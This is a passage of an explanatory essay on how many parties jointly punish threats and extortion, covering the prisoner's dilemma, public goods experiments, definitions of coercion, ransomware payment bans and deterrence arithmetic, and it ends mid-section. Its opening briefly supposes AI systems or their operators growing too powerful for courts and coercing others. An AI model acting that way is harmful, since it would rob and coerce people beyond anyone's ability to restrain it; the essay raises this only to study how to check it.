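# Enforcing cooperation among many actors: joint punishment of threats and abuse, in human societies and with powerful AI

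## Gains from cooperation, and why they need enforcing

Joint punishment is punishment that many parties impose on an offender, including parties the offender never harmed. Villagers practise it when they shun a thief, and governments do when they sanction an invader with whom they share no border. It matters most where no court or ruler stands above everyone concerned. A multipolar world is one with several powerful actors, none of which can dictate to all the rest. Relations among sovereign states are the standard example, and AI may create another. If AI systems, or the companies and governments that run them, become too powerful for any court to compel, the other parties may have to stop them from robbing and coercing others.

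Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its starting point here is that people often fail to do what would leave them all better off.

An interaction is positive-sum when the parties together gain more by cooperating than by fighting or cheating. Trade is a simple example. In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Both would be happier after a swap. But if each must decide whether to hand over a cap without knowing what the other will do, each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. Keeping the cap is an example of defecting, which means taking a private gain at others' expense by breaking a cooperative arrangement.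 If both defect, they end up worse off than if they had swapped.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played again

The caps story is a case of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that historians usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who were studying strategy at the Rand Corporation around 1950. (The name comes from a later story about two prisoners, each of whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against the other.) The lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

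| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the column player faces the same choice, so two players who care only about their own payoffs end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting.

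That reasoning depends on the players never meeting again. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each can base its move on what the other did before. A player who cheats can therefore lose future gains from cooperation. How much this loss matters to the player depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a gain one period ahead is worth now, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as a gain today).

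Suppose both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated so far, and after a single defection by anyone, defect forever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. For any payoffs with this structure, the threshold is the one-time gain from cheating divided by the gap between the cheating payoff and the punished payoff, here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The threshold rises with the cheating payoff. When Jackson and colleagues change that payoff from 5 to 10, the threshold becomes (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9.

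Ozdaglar's *Lecture 15* (2010) relates the discount factor to an interest rate r by the formula δ = 1/(1 + r). If a round lasts a year, the threshold of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent, and almost any solvent trader is more patient than that. Even the threshold of 7/9 corresponds to about 29 per cent. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that the relationship continues, a reading that John Nash pointed out in comments on a draft of Flood's report. The condition is harder to meet on this reading. A trader who expects to see a customer again with probability 0.4 has a reason to cheat that customer, however patient the trader is, because 0.4 is less than 1/2.

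The punishment also has to be believable. Grim trigger is believable in the prisoner's dilemma because once the other side has begun to defect forever, defecting back is the best reply. In some other games, punishing harms the punisher too much to be believable. Ozdaglar gives an example in which a player can hold a cheater's payoff down to zero only by losing 100 in every round, and she notes that nobody could reasonably expect the player to go through with it. A potential cheater who realizes this won't be deterred.

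Even in a repeated game, cooperation unravels in theory if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. That leaves no later cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. But when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds with a known end, the pair did not settle into constant defection. Still, the argument explains why it is risky to rely on a partner who is about to leave.

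Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since two players who both defect in every round are also in equilibrium. It can even keep people in a worse arrangement than they would reach if they met only once. In another of Ozdaglar's games, two players who meet once would earn 2 each. If they meet repeatedly and δ is at least 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which they earn only 1 each in every round, because each expects any departure, even toward the better outcome, to set off a punishment that leaves both worse off. Enforcement can sustain a foolish or oppressive rule about as well as a useful one, so anyone who recommends joint punishment has to say what it will enforce.

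### When more than two are involved

With two players, the way to punish a cheat is to stop cooperating with that cheat. In a group this is often impossible without hitting everybody else as well, and economists study the difficulty with the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran a version that many later experimenters have used. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player decides, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. If player i contributes gᵢ, that player's earnings are

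20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A contributed token costs its owner 1 and brings the owner back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gets 1.6. So each player does best by giving nothing, although the group does best when everyone gives everything:

| | A contributor earns | A non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
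| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

The player who enjoys the project without paying for it is a free rider.

In theory, grim trigger could work here too, with the same threshold as before. A free rider gains 12 once, getting 44 instead of 32, but if everyone then stops contributing, loses 12 in every later round, getting 20 instead of 32. However, the three players who contributed also lose 12 a round. A single lapse, or a single mistake about who lapsed, ends cooperation permanently, and such lapses and mistakes will happen more often in larger groups.

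A penalty aimed at particular players would be better, so Fehr and Gächter added a second stage in which the players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings from the first stage. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9, and ten points, enough to wipe out the target's earnings for the round, cost 30.

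The punishment stage raised contributions substantially. Without it, between 53 and 75 per cent of the players contributed nothing in the final round. With it, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the tokens, and in groups whose members stayed together for all ten rounds, 82.5 per cent of the players gave all 20 tokens in the last one. Players punished each other even though they were anonymous, knew when the game would end and got no money back from punishing, so purely selfish players would have had no reason to do it. The stakes were small and players could see exactly what each member of their group had done, so the percentages will not carry over to traders or governments. The experiment does establish that punishment aimed at individuals can sustain cooperation in a group where good intentions alone would not.

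### Who does the enforcing

A rule against cheating can draw its force from the victim, from a central authority or from the many.

The victim can strike back or walk away. The best-known pattern is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. This needs no organisation and suits two parties of similar strength who deal with each other often. It does little for victims who are weak or will never meet the offender again, and a calculating offender would choose such victims.

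A central authority, such as a state with courts and police, can protect the weak against the strong and can punish an offender whom the victim will never see again. But it has to be stronger than anyone it judges, so somebody has to keep it in check. A multipolar world, by definition, has no such authority.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, develop an account of law in which ordinary people do the enforcing, by withdrawing their cooperation from a wrongdoer or damaging the wrongdoer's reputation. The account assumes neither a central power to impose sanctions nor citizens who obey by disposition. Elsewhere, Hadfield and Weingast list places that apparently kept legal order in a similar way, including medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe. When many people refuse to deal with an offender but use no force, they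 are carrying out a boycott, which can be severe. Fehr and Gächter cite an account of British mining communities during the 1984 strike, where people boycotted cinemas and shops to isolate the supporters of a rival union and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs.

Enforcement by a group depends on information, because people cannot shun a cheat they do not know about. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, the threat of exclusion strongly supports cooperation in small groups, where members can observe one another accurately. In large groups, less of that information spreads. One remedy in theory is contagion, in which a person who has been cheated stops cooperating with everyone, their partners do the same, and fear of this general collapse deters cheating. Like grim trigger in the public goods game, this punishes people who did nothing wrong. Labels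 are a more promising remedy. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) proves that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically. A trader then needs to know only a stranger's current standing, not their history.

Real societies mix these methods. Jackson and Xing (2018), in *The Interaction of Communities, Religion, Governments, and Corruption*, compared countries and found that national income correlates with people's confidence that they can rely on others in their community, and with the combination of that confidence and the rule of law. They take this as a sign that community enforcement and policing can strengthen each other. The correlation is weak evidence for that, since wealth might produce both confidence and the rule of law. But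 it counts against the idea that informal enforcement is only a poor substitute that societies drop once they can afford police.

Hadfield and Weingast use "collective punishment" to mean the withdrawal of cooperation by many people. In law, the phrase usually means punishing a whole group for what one member did, as when an army burns a village because a sniper fired from one of its houses. Most people who would defend a boycott would condemn burning the village. "Joint punishment" means punishment by many parties, including some who were not harmed, while "group liability" means punishment of everyone in the offender's group, guilty or not. A hundred traders can jointly punish a cheat without punishing the cheat's family, and one commander can impose group liability alone. If the traders refuse to deal with anyone from the cheat's home town, they are doing both, and an argument for joint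 punishment does not justify the group liability.

### Ten traders and a raider

In a hypothetical example, ten parties all trade with one another, and each pair's trade is worth 1 a year to each side. Each party has nine partners, so it earns 9 a year, and the ten together earn 90. There is no court, and no party is strong enough to rule the rest.

Once a year one of the ten, the raider, picks one of the other nine at random and demands 4. If the victim refuses, the raider threatens to do 6 of damage, and inflicting that damage would cost the raider 1. With everyone's trade otherwise going on as usual, the year can end like this:

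| | Victim | Raider | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raider makes no demand | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| The victim pays | 5 | 13 | 90 |
| The victim refuses and the raider attacks | 3 | 8 | 83 |

A victim who believes the threat does better to pay, since paying leaves it with 5 and refusing leaves it with 3. (Carrying out the threat would leave the raider with 8 instead of 9, so whether the victim should believe it is a separate question about how threats work.) Of the raider's 13, 9 comes from its own trade and 4 from the victim's earnings. Nothing discourages the raider from making a new demand next year, and other parties might well start raiding when they see how much the raider gains.

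The victim can do little to punish the raider alone. If it pays and then stops trading with the raider for a year, the raider loses only 1 after gaining 4, and the victim loses 1 on top of what it paid. The raider's trade with all nine partners is worth 9 a year, more than twice what the demand brings in, so the nine together could make raiding unprofitable. But eight of them have lost nothing this year, and each one that joins a boycott gives up 1 to answer a wrong done to somebody else. Will they join when each would save money by staying out?

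## What a threat is, and why a society would punish it

The eight parties that the raider left alone this year still have a stake, because any of them may be next, and the more the raider gained from this year's demand, the more likely that is. But the ten parties often make demands of one another over prices and delivery terms, and nobody would want to punish those. Before the parties can punish the raider, they need to know how its demand differs from ordinary bargaining.

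### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a commitment to do something, if the other party disobeys, that the threatener would then rather not do. The raider's demand fits this definition, because attacking a victim who has refused leaves the raider worse off by 1. A householder who tells a trespasser "leave or I'll shoot" is also making a threat, but one who says "leave or I'll call the police" would want to call the police anyway. Schelling suggests calling this a "warning". A warning gives the other party true information about what will happen, and if it works, both sides avoid an outcome that neither wanted.

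A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other party welcomes. Most threats need an accompanying promise, because a victim who doubts that payment will end the matter has little reason to pay. It can be surprisingly hard to make a promise binding. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

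A threat is hard to believe if the threatener would rather not carry it out. Schelling lists several ways to make one believable, such as handing the decision to an agent who has no reason to hold back, or driving too fast to stop. The raider can use its reputation. Suppose next year's victim will pay 4 if the raider attacks today, but nobody will pay if it backs down. The raider loses 1 now by attacking and gains 4 a year later, so attacking is worthwhile if its discount factor is above 1/4.

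Reputation blurs Schelling's line between threats and warnings, because a raider with a reputation to protect wants to attack a victim who refuses. Ransomware gangs, criminals who lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, blur it further, since leaving the data locked takes no effort. It helps to ask what the party would do if no victim, now or later, would ever give in. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay by Samin on the online forum LessWrong, draws the line in about the same place. A landlord would evict a tenant who never paid, in order to rent the rooms to somebody else, so the demand for rent is a warning. A ransomware gang would not go to the trouble of breaking in if victims never paid, so its demand is a threat, even though leaving the data locked takes no effort once the gang is in.

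### What the victim was entitled to expect

The definition would be too broad if it required only that carrying out the threat leave the threatener worse off. One of Schelling's examples of a threat is a union that will call a costly strike unless the employer raises wages by a few cents. The strikers would lose pay and would rather work, yet most people wouldn't put them in the same class as the raider.

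Philosophers have instead asked what a proposal does to the person who receives it, starting with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account, one party coerces another when it aims to stop the other from doing something, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive, and succeeds at least partly for that reason. An ordinary offer has much the same structure. A robber proposes "keep your money and I will hurt you", and a travel agent proposes "keep your money and you get no holiday". To tell them apart, we have to compare each with a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the proposal. The robber's proposal is a threat because people can normally keep their money without getting hurt, while the travel agent's is an offer because people don't normally get free holidays.

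Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either what the recipient could predict or what the recipient had a right to expect. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave regularly offers to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer by the first meaning, since the beating would have come anyway, but a threat by the second. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose later book is a standard work on the subject, compares the proposal with how well off the recipient ought to be, which often depends on rights.

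The harm in a threat is therefore measured against what the victim was entitled to expect. A threat is then a commitment to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Extortion is the use of a threat to take something to which the threatener has no accepted claim. Someone who drives a hard bargain only withholds something the other side had no right to receive. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than last week, but is making a poorer offer, not a threat, as the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) notes in presenting Harry Frankfurt's criticism of Nozick.

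Entitlement also explains why strikes divide opinion. An employer is not entitled to workers' labour on terms they reject, so a union that says it will stop work is bargaining hard. But if the workers have signed a contract to stay until the harvest is in, the employer is entitled to their work, and the same announcement is a threat. Saying they will burn the barn is a threat regardless of the contract.

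A refusal to trade usually counts as a hard bargain too, which is why a boycott is easier to defend than a raid. But whether it does depends on what else the refusing party does. David Zimmerman imagined an employer offering a destitute person on an island work at a pittance, which is still better than having nothing. If the employer has also stopped the islander from building a boat, Zimmerman would compare the offer with the life the islander could have had by leaving, and would call it coercive. By the same reasoning, nine parties' refusal to trade with a raider is more coercive if they also sink the ships of any outsider willing to trade with it.

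Blackmail with true information is harder to classify as a threat. Publishing a true story is often lawful, as is asking for money, and the victim usually has no right to keep the truth hidden. Against that baseline, the blackmailer is selling silence. Most legal systems punish blackmail anyway, which makes sense if the baseline is instead that people are entitled to expect others to decide whether to publish for some reason other than the price of silence. A blackmailer who gains nothing by printing the story violates that expectation, unlike a journalist who would print it regardless. Someone who rejects this entitlement will still see blackmail as a hard bargain, whatever the blackmailer would gain or lose by publishing.

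### Why punishing the damage is not enough

A threat that succeeds does no visible damage, because the threatener does not need to carry it out. Schelling adds that the more certain it is that the threatener would carry out the threat, the less likely he is to have to. A society that punished only damage would therefore punish raiders whose victims refused their demands, but not those whose victims gave in.

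Successful threats can make a society poorer, because people change what they do once they know that raiding is profitable. In the ten-party example, the payment itself only moves earnings from the victim to the raider, so the total stays the same. But if each of the other nine parties then spends 0.5 a year on guards, the group loses 4.5 a year even if no attack ever takes place. Some of them may also give up honest work for raiding.

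The victim who pays has little reason to consider any of this. Paying saves the victim 2, but each later demand it encourages will cost some victim 4, even if that victim pays at once. The nine possible victims together therefore lose if the payment leads to more than half an extra demand. But the raider picks at random, so the payer's own expected cost from each extra demand is only 4/9, and the payer loses overall only if the payment leads to more than four and a half extra demands. Between those two numbers, paying is sensible for the victim but costs the group more than it saves. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

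According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a party that gives in to extortion encourages others to extort it too, whereas striking an ordinary bargain does not encourage anyone to harm it.

### Refusing, banning payment and punishing the threatener

A group can try to get its members to refuse, it can forbid them to pay, or it can punish whoever makes the demand. With suitable penalties, each of these would leave the raider with 8 after making a demand, which is less than the 9 it could have by keeping quiet:

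| Policy | What happens if the raider makes a demand | Raider | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims resolve to refuse | The victim refuses and the raider attacks | 8 | 3 |
| The law fines a payer 3 | The victim refuses and the raider attacks | 8 | 3 |
| The others punish any demand with a loss of 5 | The victim pays and the raider loses more than it took | 8 | 5 |

A victim who has only resolved to refuse may still give in, because paying leaves them better off once they face the raider. With the fine, a victim who paid would end up with 2, which is worse than refusing. Schelling noted that being unable to comply can protect people. For example, a compulsory secret ballot helps protect voters from coercion because they cannot prove how they voted. But a raider who doubts a ban on payment will make the demand anyway, and the victim then bears all the damage. Punishing the threatener instead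 spares the victim, but somebody has to find the threatener and pay for the punishment.

Schelling once suggested a perhaps impractical law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper had nobody to bargain with. In 1991 Italy passed a milder law, under which magistrates froze the assets of the victim's family. Kidnapping for ransom had been a major crime there in the 1970s, and it became rare after the law passed. The law may have helped, but kidnappings had started to fall well before then. The law also gave families who wanted to pay a reason to hide the crime from the police, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

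Governments have begun to try to counter ransomware by collectively refusing to pay. In 2023, about forty members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group convened by the United States, declared that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms. The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it and does not cover private companies.

Britain plans to go further. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransomware gangs. The ban was not yet law, but the government will put it into a National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) adds that the ban will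 also apply when a gang only steals data and threatens to publish it, and that organisations will face sanctions, including fines, if they pay.

A ban on ransom payments deters only the attackers who know whom it covers. Schelling advises a target to show its stubbornness before the threatener commits itself, because stubbornness is no use afterwards. The British government will tell infrastructure operators whether the ban covers them but will not publish a list. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that he asked the government how a ban could put off gangs that don't know which victims it covers, and that its spokesperson gave no answer. The plan also drops an earlier proposal to make victims not covered by the ban notify officials before paying. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours, but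 will disclose a payment only after making it.

Private companies outside the ban can still pay ransoms. The government considers a wider ban disproportionate, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. That leaves gangs with plenty of targets, and many gangs do not choose their victims by country. At a 2025 workshop held by the think tank RUSI, some participants doubted that the ban would reduce attacks much, partly because British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total.

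There is little evidence from elsewhere to settle the question. North Carolina banned payments by state and local government in 2021. *UK Government Leads Global Fight Against Ransomware with Public Sector Payment Ban*, published by the security software company Panda Security, reports that ten public bodies there were attacked in the first half of 2022 and none paid. The ban seems to have stopped payments, but the rate of attacks has gone up and down since, with no clear sign of deterrence. Worldwide, fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record, but gangs still collected around $820 million, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, cited by Help Net Security. Most victims already refuse to pay and the attacks continue, so a ban that covers some of the remaining payers in one country probably won't end them.

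The harm to victims who are forbidden to pay is easier to see. A hospital that cannot open its patient records has to treat people without them until it rebuilds its systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, James Neilson, an executive at the security firm OPSWAT, says the ban could make criminals of desperate victims, or leave those who obey it with long and expensive disruption. The government announced £90 million in support of the ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, and the ban mainly binds public bodies. In the ten-party example, a victim who refuses loses 2 more than one who pays, and all nine possible victims gain if the refusal discourages the raider. Shared among the nine, that extra loss would be about 0.22 each, but under a ban without compensation the victim bears all of it.

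Britain is also trying to punish the people who make the threats. It has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. But most of the gangs that attack Britain for money work from Russia, where British courts cannot reach them, and this is much of the reason the government has turned to the victims instead.

### Refusing some of the time

A target who always refuses suffers whenever a stubborn or mistaken threatener carries out the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a compromise in his online novel *planecrash*, and Samin extends it to threats in general. The target gives in at random, just rarely enough that the threatener doesn't expect to gain from making the demand.

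Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first demands $6. If the second accepts this demand slightly less than five times in six, the first earns slightly less than $5 on average and would do better by proposing an even split. The second player still gets $4 most of the time, whereas always refusing would bring nothing.

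The same calculation works for any threat. Let g be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and c what the threatener loses if the target refuses, both measured from the fair outcome. If the target gives in with probability q, the demand is unprofitable when qg < (1 − q)c, or

q < c/(c + g).

The table applies this to the $10 split, to the ten-party raider, and to Samin's version of chicken, a game in which two drivers race toward each other. In that version, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who forces the other to swerve gets 5, and each gets 2 in the fair outcome.

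| | Loss from a refusal (c) | Gain if the target gives in (g) | Give in less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $6 out of $10 | 5 | 1 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Chicken | 102 | 3 | 34/35, or 97% |
| The raider's demand for 4 | 1 | 4 | 1/5, or 20% |

The method helps the target most when carrying out the threat would be ruinous for the threatener. It helps little against the raider, since a victim who pays just under one time in five earns about 3.4 on average after a demand, compared with 3 for one who never pays. For a ransomware gang that loses almost nothing when a victim refuses, the formula gives a probability of paying close to zero.

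It also assumes that the threatener actually suffers the loss c. A bluffing raider will go home after a refusal and still earn 9, so any chance of payment makes the demand worth trying. Random refusal therefore cannot deter a bluffer, but a penalty for making the demand can.

A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what is fair. If the first player sincerely believes that she did most of the work and deserves $8, the second player, following his rule, will accept less than five times in eight. More than a third of their deals will then collapse, although neither player meant to exploit the other. People do seem to judge offers by their own standards. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites an experiment in which players were more likely to reject offers lower than what they would have offered themselves. One reader of Samin's essay accepts that the rule wastes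 little in simple games, where people's ideas of fairness are similar, but fears that in complicated real disputes it could waste nearly as much as never giving in.

Repeated offers also cause trouble. A proposer can first ask for $9 for herself, which a responder following the rule accepts nearly five times in nine, and offer an even split if refused. She then averages about $7.20. Samin suggests haggling until the other side stops improving its offer, and only then accepting or refusing at random. Another reader objects that a threatener can be just as stubborn as a target. If the target resolves to refuse no matter what, and the threatener resolves to threaten no matter what, the logic doesn't determine who gives way. The same reader suggests that cooperation among targets might break the tie.

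### Extortion in repeated games

Having many opponents also changes the prospects of a subtler kind of extortion. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose a fixed, unequal division of the gains. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting), one such strategy chooses its next move as follows:

| Last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
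|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the extortioner's long-run average payoff will exceed 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. The other player does best by always cooperating, which earns them about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73. A victim who cares only about their own earnings and thinks the extortioner will never change should therefore give in, because constant defection would earn only 1.

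But an extortioner profits only if the other player yields. When two extortioners meet, each insists on three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if neither has any, so both earn 1. Tit for tat also holds an extortioner to an average of 1, while two players who use tit for tat earn 3 each. In a large population where people copy whatever works, extortion therefore can't spread among players like these. If it becomes common for some other reason, extortioners mostly meet each other and earn 1, while a lone cooperator earns 1.91. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund confirmed this in a 2013 analysis of evolving populations, where extortion helped cooperation get started but did not last.

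They also found exceptions. Extortioners persist in very small populations, and they do well when two separate groups deal with each other and one adapts more slowly. The slower group gains more because the faster one learns to give in. A single powerful party that never changes its demands while many weaker parties adjust to it looks more like these exceptions than like the large mixed population.

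### Threatening those who threaten

If the nine parties announce that they will stop trading with anyone who makes demands like the raider's, they too are making a threat, at least in Schelling's sense, because each would lose 1 by carrying it out. Schelling put most of organised society's threats to prosecute crimes in the same category as extortion.

The usual answer goes back to Immanuel Kant. Kant wrote that coercion hinders freedom, but that coercion can be justified when it prevents someone from violating another's rights, because it then hinders a hindrance to freedom. In the ten-party example, a party that makes no demands keeps its 9 under the nine parties' rule, while the raider's victim can only choose between 5 and 3. All ten parties could also adopt the rule against one another at once, and nobody would lose anything if everyone respected it, but they could not all profit from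 raiding one another.

This works as long as everyone agrees about the baseline. Suppose two parties both believe they own a harbour, and each tells the other to keep out or lose its boats. Each sees its own threat as deterring theft and the other's as extortion. The United Nations Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force, but it doesn't decide who owns the harbour. Agreement among the powerful isn't enough either. Slave owners might all agree that a runaway has robbed his master, and their threats to punish him would protect a baseline they all shared. The people bound by a rule have to count too, but if it needed consent from every one of them, a raider could escape it by refusing to agree. A more workable standard, which the slave owners' rule fails, is that a rule should bind its enforcers on the same terms as everyone else.

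Samin raises a different doubt, about whether such threats would work. He thinks sufficiently intelligent agents would ignore a punishment that exists only to influence them, but would still have to take account of others who locked them up or refused to trade with them for their own reasons. A reader replies that a state has its own reason to punish, as a lesson to others, so even a very intelligent citizen should take the law seriously. The reply is right about states with a reputation to keep, but Samin's distinction still helps in choosing a penalty. Suppose that trading with the raider exposes a party to a demand for 4, which staying away would avoid. If the chance of such a demand is above one in four, staying away saves more on average than the 1 of lost trade. The party would then want to stay away anyway, so announcing this in advance would only be a warning.

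Announcing a penalty beforehand doesn't make it fair. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (2022) considers rules that let owners recover stolen property by force only after asking for it back, and asks whether the request can justify force that would otherwise be excessive. It is hard to see how it could, since asking first doesn't reduce the injury. Fairness also depends on the penalty's purpose. The nine are restoring the baseline if they boycott the raider until it returns the 4 it took and stops making demands, but they become raiders themselves if they continue until it pays them 10 a year in tribute.

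## How severe, certain and lasting a punishment must be

If the nine parties boycotted the raider only until it returned the 4, it could still gain from raiding. It would lose little more than the 4 if they caught it quickly, and keep the 4 if they didn't catch it. To deter raids, a penalty must exceed the gain, and by a wider margin the more often raids go unpunished.

### The deterrence condition

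Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice: people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. Suppose an offence brings a gain g, and with probability p the offender later suffers a loss L. For someone who cares only about the average result, the offence does not pay if

pL > g.

Here p is the chance that the offender is punished, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody notices the offence. A ransomware gang announces its own attack, but the victim may not know who the gang is, and the police may be unable to arrest its members.

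The raider loses 9 if all nine partners boycott it for a year. Ignoring any delay, this deters a demand for 4 only if p, the probability of punishment, is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If the raider must also hand back the 4, it loses 13 in all, and p needs to be above only 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

Suppose the nine punish just one raid in four. The loss would then have to exceed 16, and they cannot withhold more than 9 in a year, so they have to boycott for longer. If the boycott starts the year after the raid and lasts T years, the raider's expected loss is

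¼ × 9 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

| Length of boycott | Expected loss, patient raider (δ = 0.9) | Expected loss, impatient raider (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.03 | 1.13 |
| 2 years | 3.85 | 1.69 |
| 3 years | 5.49 | 1.97 |
| Forever | 20.25 | 2.25 |

A two-year boycott is slightly too short to deter the patient raider, but three years is enough. No boycott is long enough to deter the impatient raider, because it hardly cares about the later years. The nine can deter it only by catching it more often or punishing it sooner.

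Judges have long held that certainty deters more than severity. Becker cites early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that mostly support this view, and he infers that criminals like risk. Impatience would also explain the pattern. Doubling the chance of punishment doubles the expected loss, but doubling a three-year boycott to six years adds only 73 per cent to the loss for the patient raider and about 12 per cent for the impatient one. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed later research in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence that certainty deters than that severity does.

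Severity still has an appeal, because if offenders respond only to the product pL, a society can save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly. But Becker notes that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Another obstacle is the loss caused by the punishment itself. A fine passes money to someone else, so society loses almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it, while prison makes society lose more than the prisoner does. A boycott is more like prison. Each year, the raider loses 9 and each of its nine partners loses 1, so the ten together lose 18.

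### What mistakes do to permanent punishment

A permanent boycott would deter the patient raider even if the nine punished only one raid in twenty. If they never made mistakes, they would also lose no trade, because nobody would raid and they would never have to carry out the boycott. But if they had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly convicting each party each year, permanent boycotts would have shut out about half of the ten after 35 years. If the outcasts traded with nobody, the remaining five would earn a total of 20 a year, compared with 90 for the original ten. With three-year boycotts, an innocent party would spend about 6 per cent of its time shut out.

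Wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence, because a party that may lose its trade anyway has less reason to behave. If q is the chance of convicting a party that did nothing, the condition becomes

(p − q)L > g.

With a three-year boycott and p at one in four, the expected loss from raiding falls from 5.49 to 5.05 when q is 2 per cent, and to 3.29 when q is 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is again smaller than the gain from raiding.

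A permanent boycott of all a raider's trade also leaves it with no trade to lose, so the threat of another boycott can't deter its next raid. Even with a shorter boycott, each new raid must add years to it to deter further raids.

Punishing everyone whenever the group's results fall short, as grim trigger does in the public goods game, is worse still. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) explains why this fails in large groups. If chance affects what each member achieves, the total will often miss a strict target through bad luck, and the punishment will keep destroying cooperation. A lenient target avoids that, but then one person's conduct almost never decides whether the group meets it, so each member has little reason not to shirk. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that the patience members need for such punishment to work grows almost exponentially with the size of the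 group.

### Short punishments and the temptation to forgive

A punishment can be short if it is severe enough and returning to cooperation is attractive. Dilip Abreu showed this for firms that collude to keep prices high, in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986). When one firm cheats, all of them flood the market and lose money for a while (the stick), then return to colluding (the carrot).

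The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each for cooperating and 5 for cheating a cooperator, can show how this works if the players have a third option, a price war. Both lose 2 if they both fight, while a player who stays out when the other fights gets 0. After any cheating, both must fight for one round and then cooperate again. If either stays out, both must fight in the next round before they return to cooperating.

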